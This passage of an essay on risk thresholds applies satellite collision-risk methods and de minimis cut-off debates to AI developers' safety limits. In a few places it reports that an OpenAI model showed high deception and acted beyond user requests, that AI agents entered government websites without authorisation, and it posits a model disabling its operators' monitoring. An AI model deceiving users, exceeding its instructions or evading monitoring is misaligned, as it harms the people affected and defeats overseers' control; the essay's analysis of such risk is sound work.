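Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of many separate events ends in disaster. If the events are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The aggregate risk is therefore

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that event i ends in disaster and ∏ means multiplying over all the events.

Suppose an operator acts only when the collision probability (Pc) reaches 1 in 10,000, and ignores 1,000 conjunctions that each fall just below that. The chance of surviving them all is 0.9999^1000, or about 90.5 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. A typical satellite runs much less risk than this because most real conjunctions fall far below the threshold, but the threshold alone doesn't guarantee it.

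When the probabilities are small, the total risk is close to their sum, which here is 10 per cent. The operator can therefore treat its limit on total risk as an allowance, and each ignored conjunction uses up part of it. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would cover about ten conjunctions, each with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000.

To turn the limit into a threshold, the operator ranks the conjunctions it expects over the satellite's life by Pc. It plans to avoid them from the top down until the remaining, or residual, risk is within the limit. The threshold is the Pc at which it stops. If all manoeuvres use the same resources and all collisions do the same damage, an operator with a fixed budget would use the same ranking, and only the stopping point would differ.

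### Targets in orbit

ESA works from a target for total risk, usually a relative one. Merz and colleagues report that analysts typically aim to remove 90 per cent of the collision risk for missions run from ESA's operations centre. The analysts simulate the mission several times, varying the assumed age of the tracking data, the accuracy of the catalogue and the mission's end date, and choose a threshold that achieves the 90 per cent reduction in all or most of the runs.

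The large satellite at 600 kilometres would pass this test with the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, because manoeuvring at that threshold removed 95 per cent of its risk even when the tracking data were two days old. In another of the ESA examples, the same threshold requires 2.9 manoeuvres a year at about 520 kilometres and 1.8 at about 720. The higher satellite faces more risk before manoeuvres but less after them, partly because drag makes paths harder to predict at lower altitudes.

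An absolute limit is stricter, because the operator can't meet it just by removing a large share of a large risk. Hall (2019), in *Determining Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data*, calculated what such a limit requires. Hall resampled nearly ten years of recorded conjunctions for the Hubble Space Telescope to create histories for imaginary satellites in similar orbits. The risk of hitting a catalogued object during the rest of the mission had to be at most 1 in 1,000. The table gives the results for a combined radius of 10 metres. The last column is the yearly rate multiplied by the length of the mission.

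| Time left in orbit | Threshold | Manoeuvres a year | Manoeuvres in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 years | 0.85 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 15 years | 0.11 in 10,000 | 5.7 | 86 |

The longest mission lasts seven and a half times as long as the shortest but needs more than a hundred times as many manoeuvres. It has more conjunctions, and because they all share one allowance for total risk, the operator also has to manoeuvre for conjunctions with a much lower collision probability.

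These thresholds include a safety margin. Hall assumed that one extra conjunction, exactly at the threshold, would go untreated. On the two-year mission, that event takes up about 41 per cent of the allowance.

A designer who knows the limit early enough can meet it with a smaller satellite or a faster control system instead of a bigger propellant tank. On a five-year mission, a satellite with a combined radius of 20 metres needs 7.7 manoeuvres a year, while one with a radius of 5 metres needs 0.1. An operator who can commit to a manoeuvre six hours before the closest approach needs 0.3 a year, compared with 1.1 for one who must commit 36 hours before.

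The threshold loosens as the mission gets shorter, as it did in the propellant example, but here the reason is that the allowance is divided among fewer conjunctions. An operator who recalculates every year has to deduct the part of the allowance already used. Suppose the operator instead gives the satellite a new allowance of 1 in 1,000 each January and spreads it evenly over the remaining years. Over a fifteen-year mission, the total risk as seen from launch is then about 3.3 in 1,000, even though every yearly calculation met the limit.

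Hall describes the estimates as rough. They apply only to orbits in the archive, and they assume that future conjunctions will resemble past ones.

### One threshold, several totals

Two satellites with the same threshold can end up with very different amounts of risk. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, took NASA's conjunction records for 2021 to 2024 and used the data available one day before each closest approach. They replaced every Pc above 1 in 10,000 with 3.1 in a million, roughly what NASA expects a manoeuvre to achieve, and recalculated the aggregate. The share of risk removed is the fractional risk reduction:

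fractional risk reduction = 1 − residual risk / aggregate risk without manoeuvres

For Hubble it was only 32 per cent. Hubble can't manoeuvre, so the calculation is hypothetical, but it means that about two-thirds of the telescope's calculated risk came from conjunctions that the usual threshold would ignore. The results also vary widely among the Earth-observing satellite Terra, the Fermi gamma-ray telescope and the weather satellite NOAA 20.

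| Satellite | Aggregate risk without manoeuvres | Residual risk | Fractional risk reduction | Average probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 3.7% | 0.34% | 91% | 71% |
| Fermi | 1.2% | 0.67% | 46% | 39% |
| NOAA 20 | 0.43% | 0.14% | 67% | 70% |

Terra would pass ESA's 90 per cent test and NOAA 20 would fail it, even though Terra is left with more than twice as much risk. None of the three satellites would stay within 1 in 1,000 even for these four years. An operator who cares about total risk therefore needs to set an absolute limit and calculate a separate threshold for each satellite.

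The last column comes from a different measure, the probability of detection, which is the chance that Pc would exceed the threshold in time for the operator to act if a direct hit were coming. For a round cloud of uncertainty, it is roughly 1 − 2Tσ²/R², where T is the threshold, σ the width of the cloud and R the combined radius. With R at 10 metres and T at 1 in 10,000, the operator would detect 92 per cent of direct hits if σ were 200 metres and half if it were 500. Beyond about 707 metres it would detect none, because the cloud would be so spread out that even a predicted direct hit would have a Pc below the threshold.

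On this measure, the usual threshold would catch 71 per cent of Terra's collisions, compared with the 91 per cent estimated by summing Pc values. Morris and colleagues consider the lower figure the more reliable guide to the share of collisions avoided, because Pc may not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

Hubble's aggregate risk for the four years, using the last data before each encounter, was about 1.2 per cent. Interpreting this to mean that about 12 of 1,000 such telescopes would be hit in the same traffic relies on an unstated assumption about how common each miss distance is before anyone takes a measurement. Analysts know how tracking errors scatter, so they can work out which estimates are likely for any true miss distance. Operators need to know which true distances are likely given one estimate. Analysts can calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities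 on new evidence, but only after making that assumption.

The standard Pc calculation starts by assuming that every position in the encounter plane is equally likely. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but real objects may not pass equally often at every distance, and a different starting assumption would give a different Pc. A Pc of 1 in 10,000 therefore describes how strongly the operator should believe in a collision given its data, and 10,000 such conjunctions need not produce one collision on average.

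Morris and colleagues compared the summed Pc with a model that treats debris like a gas and estimates how often a satellite would be struck. For NOAA 20 the two methods roughly agreed. For ICESat-2, which measures ice from a lower orbit, the summed Pc was much higher than the model's estimate, so at least one method must be wrong there.

This problem is worse when an operator fixes the total risk than when it fixes the number of manoeuvres. If every Pc were three times too high, an operator with a fixed number of manoeuvres would still rank the conjunctions correctly and act on the right ones. An operator with a fixed risk limit would act on many more conjunctions than the limit required. If every Pc were three times too low, the operator with the risk limit would exceed it without knowing.

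An operator can fix the detection rate in advance by assuming that a collision is coming and manoeuvring unless the data are inconsistent with one. This test could be set to miss only one direct hit in 10,000, but NASA's analysts made a preliminary estimate that it would then require about eight times as many manoeuvres.

### Why a large fleet needs a lower threshold

A company with 10,000 satellites could hold each one to a lifetime collision risk of 1 in 1,000 and still expect to lose ten. To keep the chance of any collision in the fleet to 10 per cent, it would have to hold each satellite to about 1 in 100,000. Ignoring a single conjunction with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000 would use nearly ten times that allowance.

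SpaceX's internet service, Starlink, has more than 10,000 satellites. In a July filing to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says its threshold for manoeuvring is a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times stricter than the usual threshold. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres, 65,137 by older satellites and 142,015 by newer ones. Each satellite therefore made manoeuvres at a rate of 36 to 46 a year, compared with about three a year for each of ESA's Sentinels.

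According to the filing, this approach requires a significant engineering investment in more capable satellites, and the manoeuvres themselves "carry considerable cost". SpaceX also retires satellites on the basis of long-term reliability forecasts. It accepts that it may bring down many that would never have failed, to avoid leaving a few in orbit that can no longer steer. These practices fit the second view, in which the operator pays for whatever the standard requires. But SpaceX justifies the threshold as caution and does not derive it from a stated limit for the fleet. SpaceX also uses the filing to press the regulator to make competitors publish the same figures, so it has a reason to present its own practice favourably.

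Even under a strict threshold, each manoeuvre leaves some risk of collision. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says that a manoeuvre lowers the probability of collision to about one in a million, and expects SpaceX to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. At that risk per manoeuvre, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is 63 per cent. Lewis's figure looks high for SpaceX's current rule, which triggers a manoeuvre at 3 in 10 million, since the manoeuvre ought to leave less risk than that. But even at 3 in 10 million per manoeuvre, the chance would be 26 per cent.

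The number of dangerous encounters also grows faster than the fleet. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in one band of orbits roughly quadruples the pairs that could collide. He wants regulators to ask companies, before launch, how many manoeuvres a constellation will need each year and whether its satellites carry enough fuel and automation to perform them. A regulator could then refuse a fleet whose budget was too small for its risk.

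The effect of a limit on each fleet's total risk also depends on how many satellites each company owns. If 10,000 companies each flew one satellite, they could create as much danger in orbit as one company with 10,000, while each kept its own risk below 1 in 1,000. The large company would need a far stricter action threshold to meet the same limit, although its satellites were no more dangerous. If the aim is to protect the orbit, the limit has to apply to the combined risk from all operators, and someone has to divide the allowance among them.

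### A total limit for an AI developer

The four failure modes from the first view, again with invented figures, illustrate how a limit would work for an AI developer. The developer takes the measures in order of deaths averted per staff-month, and each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

| Measure added | Staff-months so far | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected deaths remaining |
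|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.11% | 211 |
| Against help with a biological weapon | 40 | 1.06% | 161 |
| Against loss of monitoring | 100 | 1.06% | 131 |
| Against an attack on a power grid | 120 | 0.46% | 125 |
| Against stray copies of the model | 170 | 0.46% | 124.5 |

The satellite formula works poorly here. The chance of at least one disaster hardly changes during the first 100 staff-months, although that work prevents 80 expected deaths. It then falls by more than half when the developer works on the power grid, because a grid attack is the most likely of the four disasters, though also the smallest. A developer held to a 0.6 per cent chance of any disaster could comply by doing only the grid work, which takes 20 staff-months, but 205 of the 211 expected deaths would remain. Satellite operators can add up probabilities because one collision does them about as much harm as another.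 An AI developer needs a limit on expected loss, or separate limits for disasters of different sizes.

Under the first view, a company could make a danger count as negligible by cutting its safety budget. A limit on expected loss solves this problem. If the limit were 131 expected deaths, a company that cut its budget from 100 staff-months to 40 would breach it, because 161 expected deaths would remain.

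The limit can also lead to waste. Reducing expected deaths from 125 to 124.5 takes 50 staff-months, which might save more lives if used almost anywhere else. The limit can also let a developer stop too soon. If it is 131, the developer has no obligation to work on the power grid, although 20 staff-months there would avert six more expected deaths. A sensible developer would treat the limit as a maximum and keep reducing risk below it for as long as further measures were worth the staff time.

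### What AI developers have adopted

AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, found capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI and Magic, whose policies are among the nine, put more weight on numerical benchmarks than most of the others. But a benchmark score measures how well a model performs a task, and a high score can go with a low or a high probability of catastrophe.

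To calculate total risk from a model's capabilities, a developer would also have to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often its safeguards will fail and how much damage would follow. Two equally capable models can differ greatly in risk if one has a hundred users and the other a hundred million. A capability threshold is like a rule that large satellites need extra tracking, because it identifies where care is necessary but doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

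The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical level, the company also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework uses the word "sufficiently" where a satellite operator would use a number, so the tolerable total risk depends on the judgement of whoever applies the word.

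The standard can determine the effort even without a number. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company responded to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models at work, and this monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covered. The company reports great cost and delays to its research.

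The new monitoring has its own action threshold. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the test that assumes a collision is coming, this rule makes action the default, which leads to more interruptions but fewer missed dangers.

In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused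 training of its most advanced models the week before. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These decisions follow the order that the second view recommends, since OpenAI kept its standard and delayed the release. But they are weak evidence that a developer can work from a total risk. OpenAI's public reasons concerned how the model behaved, and Jain's "bar" was not a stated probability of harm. A reader can't tell from them whether the model was slightly or far too dangerous, or how much risk OpenAI would have accepted.

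### Who sets the limit

At OpenAI, the people who run the company also decide how much risk is tolerable. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A satellite's owner usually sets its risk limit too, but a bad choice mainly endangers the owner's own satellite, while an AI company's limit can apply to people who had no say in it.

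The combined risk from several developers can also be too high even if each one meets its limit. If five companies each kept their yearly risk of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000, and the risks were independent, the public would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 200. A company that applied the limit separately to each new model would make the same mistake as the satellite operator who grants a fresh allowance every January. A regulator could set one total for the public and divide it among the companies, but it would then have to decide whether a new company gets a share and, if so, whose share to reduce.

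Law has begun to shape what the companies do. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the document explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the legal one. A disaster could therefore count towards the total under one document but not the other, so the definitions would have to be reconciled before a common limit could be set.

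A developer also needs evidence that it has met the limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unplanned complexity. A safety case has to argue that the risk is below some level, so someone still has to decide what that level should be.

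Merz and colleagues call it "somewhat questionable" for a mission's owner to prescribe a collision risk in advance, because many other ways of losing a satellite are hard to calculate and therefore hard to compare with a collision. ESA's software also separates the risk an operator chooses to ignore from the risk posed by objects too small to track. The doubt about absolute limits applies with more force to AI, because a developer can count only the failure modes it has thought of. If it allocates its whole allowance to those, the true total will exceed the limit by the risk it missed, so it needs to leave part of the allowance unused.

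### When no affordable effort is enough

A limit may be impossible to meet with existing safeguards, however large the budget. In the staff-month example, all four measures together leave 124.5 expected deaths, so meeting a limit of 120 would require inventing a better safeguard or changing the product. A satellite operator can plan a shorter mission or build a smaller satellite, and an AI developer can release a model to fewer users, remove its internet access or withhold it altogether.

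Each option gives up something of value. A model that stays in the laboratory can't help cure diseases or earn money, and a limit on harm ignores the benefits it might have brought. A supporter of the limit can reply that people accept this elsewhere, as when a regulator grounds an airliner that thousands of passengers want to board. That reply works only if the limit is reasonable, and setting a reasonable limit requires considering the benefits at some point. The second view weighs harms and benefits earlier, before the company has a finished model and a release date to protect.

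If the developer instead raises the limit to 125 because that is what 120 staff-months can achieve, the budget has set the threshold. Competition makes this more tempting. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate safeguards, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. If every developer adopts this exception for what rivals have released, the least cautious company sets the limit for all of them. The argument for the exception is that once a dangerous capability is widely available, a second model that offers it may add little danger, while a company that holds back loses customers to a less careful rival.

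A shared limit would remove that excuse. In a policy statement, OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggests perplexity as the common measure, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Companies could compute it on an agreed set of texts without first agreeing on the probability of any disaster. But it would limit how capable models become, and equally capable models can carry different risks if one developer monitors its model closely and another doesn't, so it would cap the danger only roughly. Companies that spent more on safeguards still couldn't build more capable models than the limit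 allowed, so it would give them no reason to make the effort that the second view demands.

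## Third view: ignore probabilities below a fixed cut-off

Some philosophers and regulators hold that very improbable risks should not count at all. They use a de minimis cut-off, a probability below which they disregard any risk, however much harm it could cause. An operator with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 would see no reason to avoid a 1-in-a-million conjunction, even if the manoeuvre had no downside. An operator without a cut-off may also leave that conjunction alone, to save propellant for better uses, but would still count the risk and would avoid it if the manoeuvre had no downside.

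An AI developer with the same cut-off would exclude failure modes below it before ranking the rest or adding them up. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) distinguishes this from accepting a risk. Patients who take a medicine despite a high risk of side effects have weighed that risk against the benefit, whereas someone who applies a cut-off doesn't weigh the risk at all.

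### Why anyone would want a cut-off

The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed counting very small probabilities as zero in the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds one dollar to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price to play, although three games in four pay 4 dollars or less. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the player ignores games of 17 flips or more, and the game is worth about 16 dollars.

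Philosophers call this probability discounting. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we ought to do it. Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He objects that people who always maximise it will sometimes needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes the weaker claim that discounting is rational but optional. According to Kosonen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Smith allows the cut-off to vary, and in a gamble with finitely many outcomes it could lie below every relevant probability. Smith's view therefore gives a developer with a finite list of failure modes little support for ignoring any of them.

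Much of this view's appeal comes from far-fetched scenarios. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith discusses a shopper choosing between two grocers. The route to one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings, so the shopper is slightly more likely to crash into an envoy's car, keep the envoy from urgent negotiations and so trigger a nuclear war. Nuclear war is so bad that even this minute chance of it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. He thinks the shopper is allowed to ignore this risk.

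An AI company's safety team could receive similar stories, such as a letter describing a chain of events that leads from a model's spelling corrections to the end of humanity. If the team replies that the chance is one in a trillion, the writer can claim a larger loss. With a suitable cut-off, the team can dismiss the letter however large the claimed loss. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* warns that people who let tiny probabilities govern their decisions would have to spend their time pursuing minute chances of infinite value.

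### Where to put it

Supporters of a cut-off disagree widely about where to set it. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. Under Monton's cut-off, the safety team would have to take even the one-in-a-trillion letter seriously, so a developer can't use his argument to justify ignoring failure modes at one in a million.

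That figure is more familiar from regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has used a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as a limit for residues of animal drugs in food. A developer could easily misapply this limit by treating it as an annual one. If a failure that would kill everyone had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, each person's risk over 80 years would be about 80 times the limit.

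Any exact cut-off looks arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson recount that the philosopher Martin Peterson asked why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. Peterson proposed making the cut-off vague, since we can recognise clear cases without agreeing on the borderline ones, and a lifetime risk of one in a trillion seemed clearly small enough to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people bear the risk. In an imaginary population of 10²⁰, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would kill about 100 million people.

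Monton lets each individual choose the cut-off. Kosonen finds this reasonable for personal preferences but less so in ethics. This approach is therefore a poor fit for an AI developer, whose choice affects everyone its models could harm.

A cut-off also creates a sudden jump in how much a risk counts. Suppose the probability of a failure that would kill a million people rises from 0.99 to 1.01 in 100,000. A developer with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 goes from counting no expected deaths to counting about ten. Monton discusses reducing the probabilities just above the cut-off to soften the jump, but Kosonen points out that a large enough payoff can offset the reduction.

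The quality of the evidence might be a less arbitrary basis for ignoring a probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give definite probabilities to very improbable outcomes, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. Coarse evidence is certainly a reason to distrust a figure like one in a trillion, but it may not rule out one in a million, so it doesn't show that zero is the right replacement. If developers rounded down whenever their evidence was too coarse, they could end up ignoring the AI failures they understood least.

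### Remedies that cost little or nothing

Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a committee choosing between two playground paints that are identical, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the cut-off, the committee has to regard the paints as equally good. But the safe paint is better if such a child uses the playground, and just as good otherwise. Decision theorists call this statewise dominance, and most of them think a rational person would never be indifferent in such a case.

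Martin Smith offers two replies. The first is to accept the result, since anyone entitled to ignore the sick child is also entitled to treat the paints alike. The second is to break ties by ordinary expected utility, counting even the probabilities below the cut-off, so that the committee picks the safe paint.

The tie-break works only when the remedy is free. If the safe paint costs a cent more, there is no tie, and a committee that ignores the danger will buy the other paint. Few safety measures at an AI company are free. Suppose an engineer could spend an hour switching on an extra log, which would halve a 1-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. That would avert 50 expected deaths. A developer whose threshold comes from a budget would do the work, because the threshold is lower for remedies that take little time, but a developer with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000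 would have no reason to do it.

Insurance raises a similar difficulty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that people who set a probability to zero will refuse any bet on it. A developer who rounded a 1-in-a-million chance of failure to zero would refuse to pay one cent for insurance that paid 100 million dollars if the failure happened.

### Dividing a danger until it disappears

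The probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. In the earlier invented figures, the failure mode in which a model disables its operators' monitoring has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and would kill a million people. With a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, the developer has to count it. Now suppose an analyst splits this failure mode into 100 equally likely, mutually exclusive variants, according to which log the model disables first and how it gets access. Each has a probability of 1 in a million, so the developer ignores them all.

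| How the analyst lists the danger | Probability of each entry | Expected deaths with no cut-off | Expected deaths counted with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure mode | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 variants | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 variants | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 |

The model is equally dangerous in every row. If the variants are equally likely, each one falls below the cut-off once the list has eleven of them, and the calculation then ignores the danger entirely. A thorough team will tend to list more variants than a careless one, and will therefore count less of the risk. A manager who wants to release the model could get the same result by asking for a more detailed list.

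Groups of people can be divided in the same way. Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a 1-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one is almost certain. But if 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide separately, every town may judge the risk to its own residents negligible and allow the chemical. Lundgren and Stefánsson use this pattern to argue that local cut-offs can amount to ignoring a sure death.

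One reply is to treat two outcomes as different only if the decision-maker prefers one to the other. The 100 variants then merge into one failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, provided each would kill the same number of people. If the death tolls differ even slightly, the variants count as separate outcomes again.

In one version of a game described in Pruss's *How to discount small probabilities* (2022), a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and 999. The average prize is 499 dollars, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each of the 1,001 outcomes has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so a player with that cut-off would ignore them all. Kosonen suggests that in such cases people might lower the cut-off until some outcome counts. This solves the problem for the game but not for the AI developer. "No disaster" has a probability of 99.99 per cent and already counts,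 so Kosonen's suggestion gives the developer no reason to lower the cut-off.

### Applying the cut-off to everything at once

The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of all the bad outcomes and compare the total with the cut-off. In the monitoring example the total is 1 in 10,000 however many outcomes are listed, so the developer has to count it. Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith take a similar approach to repeated choices and would evaluate them together when they are relevantly alike. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seatbelts this way. A seatbelt is very unlikely to save a life on any one trip, but wearing one is a sensible way to reduce the overall risk of driving.

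This repair takes a lot of work. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that a regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider the whole population, far into the future, along with the other chemicals likely to come into use. A common reason for a cut-off is to spare people with limited time from analysing everything, but under the repaired version a developer has to estimate all the small probabilities before it knows whether it may ignore them.

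The developer would also rarely find that the cut-off allows it to ignore a risk. The four failure modes in the earlier tables have a combined probability of 1.11 per cent, more than a thousand times the cut-off. Even the 1-in-a-million chance that copies of the model spread would count, because it is part of that total. The developer would then need another way to decide what to work on, such as a budget or a limit on aggregate risk.

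Someone also has to decide which risks to add together before applying the cut-off. As with a limit on total risk, a company could apply the cut-off to each model separately. Fifty releases a year, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, would then all fall below it, although their combined yearly risk is about 25 times the cut-off.

Kosonen examines a compromise called Tail Discounting, in which the decision-maker ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to a total probability equal to the cut-off. In the monitoring example, the developer would ignore the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 100,000, and still count 90 of the 100 expected deaths. But this method discards the worst outcomes first. If nine of the 100 variants would kill a billion people each and the others a million each, the expected loss would be about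 9,100 deaths, and the developer would still count only about 90.

A cut-off could instead apply only where the probability rests on strong knowledge. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that their objections still apply at every level of confidence for which someone sets a cut-off. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to Aven and Seif, who defend the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk ...".

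### A series of choices that ends in a sure loss

A money pump is a series of trades in which someone pays for a thing they could have kept for free, even though they know all the trades in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses such cases to test whether preferences are rational. Kosonen applies the test to probability discounting.

Suppose a player uses a cut-off of 1 in 100,000, cares only about money and owns a ticket with a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of winning 1 million dollars. If the ticket wins, a dealer will offer to exchange the prize for a coin toss that pays 10 million dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The player knows they will accept, because the toss has an expected payout of 5 million dollars. The ticket therefore gives them a 0.75 in 100,000 chance of 10 million dollars, which is below the cut-off, so they treat the ticket as worthless.

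The dealer now offers, for 5 dollars, to replace the ticket with an identical one without the later exchange. The new ticket has an expected value of 15 dollars, so the player pays, even though they could have had the same chance for free by refusing both offers. A player who didn't ignore small probabilities would value the original ticket at 75 dollars and keep it.

The player could avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse the coin toss and sticking to that plan. Kosonen replies that the same strategy leads to disaster when large losses are possible. For example, suppose there is a 2 in 100,000 chance that tests on an AI model will reveal a rare warning sign, and that a model with this sign has a 49 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if released. Otherwise, a release brings a small profit. The developer must choose a plan before the tests.

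If the developer plans to release the model whatever the tests show, the chance of catastrophe is 0.98 in 100,000, which is below the cut-off, so it ignores it. If it plans to withhold a model that shows the warning sign, it has a 2 in 100,000 chance of losing the profit, which is above the cut-off, so it counts it. It therefore plans to release regardless, however many people the catastrophe would kill. If the sign then appears and the developer sticks to its plan, it will accept a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe for a small profit.

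Supporters of discounting can say that no dealer will ever offer them such trades. Kosonen answers that the trades only expose a fault in the preferences, and that the disaster case is unacceptable even if nobody exploits it. A developer with these preferences would sign a contract in advance binding it to release the model. But Kosonen notes that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on value are vulnerable to money pumps too, and will accept gambles that they are almost certain to lose.

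Discounters also need a procedure for deciding which small probabilities to ignore. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that any such procedure either lets some tiny probabilities dominate after all or produces circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Abnormality instead of probability

Martin Smith's own theory replaces the probability cut-off with one based on abnormality, meaning how much special explanation an event would need, given the evidence, if it happened. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown, whereas a poker opponent getting a better hand needs no special explanation. Smith allows people to ignore sufficiently abnormal possibilities and weigh the rest by their probabilities.

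This solves the worst part of the division problem. A danger is exactly as abnormal as its least abnormal variant, so if the whole danger is too normal to ignore, at least one variant is also too normal to ignore. The developer with 100 ways to lose its monitoring could no longer ignore all of them, although it might still ignore some.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that abnormal dangers can be cheap to prevent or exceptionally severe. Addison's disease is abnormal but has a fairly cheap treatment. Extreme levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials are more abnormal than moderate levels, and more harmful. Martin Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. We can't ignore the possibility of a high radon level if we know only that levels are low on average, because a high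 level would need no special explanation. Perhaps we could ignore it if the materials had passed thorough tests, since a high level would then need explaining.

By the same reasoning, an AI developer's record would matter. Now that OpenAI has disclosed that some of its agents exceeded their instructions, a model that evaded its monitoring would need less explanation, and a developer would find it harder to justify ignoring that possibility. Thorough tests could justify ignoring it again, but only if they would have caught the failure.

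Critics also object that abnormality does not add up across events as real risks do. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, argues that reinterpreting the theory, particularly what counts as maximal risk, can partly meet this objection. The difficulty is serious for a satellite fleet. A collision after any one avoidance manoeuvre would be abnormal, and by Smith's original measure a collision somewhere among a million manoeuvres is no less abnormal than the least abnormal of those individual collisions. At the risk per manoeuvre that Lewis gave for Starlink, such a collision is more likely than not, yet an operator who judged only by abnormality could ignore it.

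## Fourth view: weigh every catastrophe by its size, however improbable

On the fourth view, no probability is low enough by itself to justify ignoring a catastrophe, because a large enough loss can always offset the low probability. A developer without a cut-off therefore has to weigh even the least probable catastrophes by the harm they would do.

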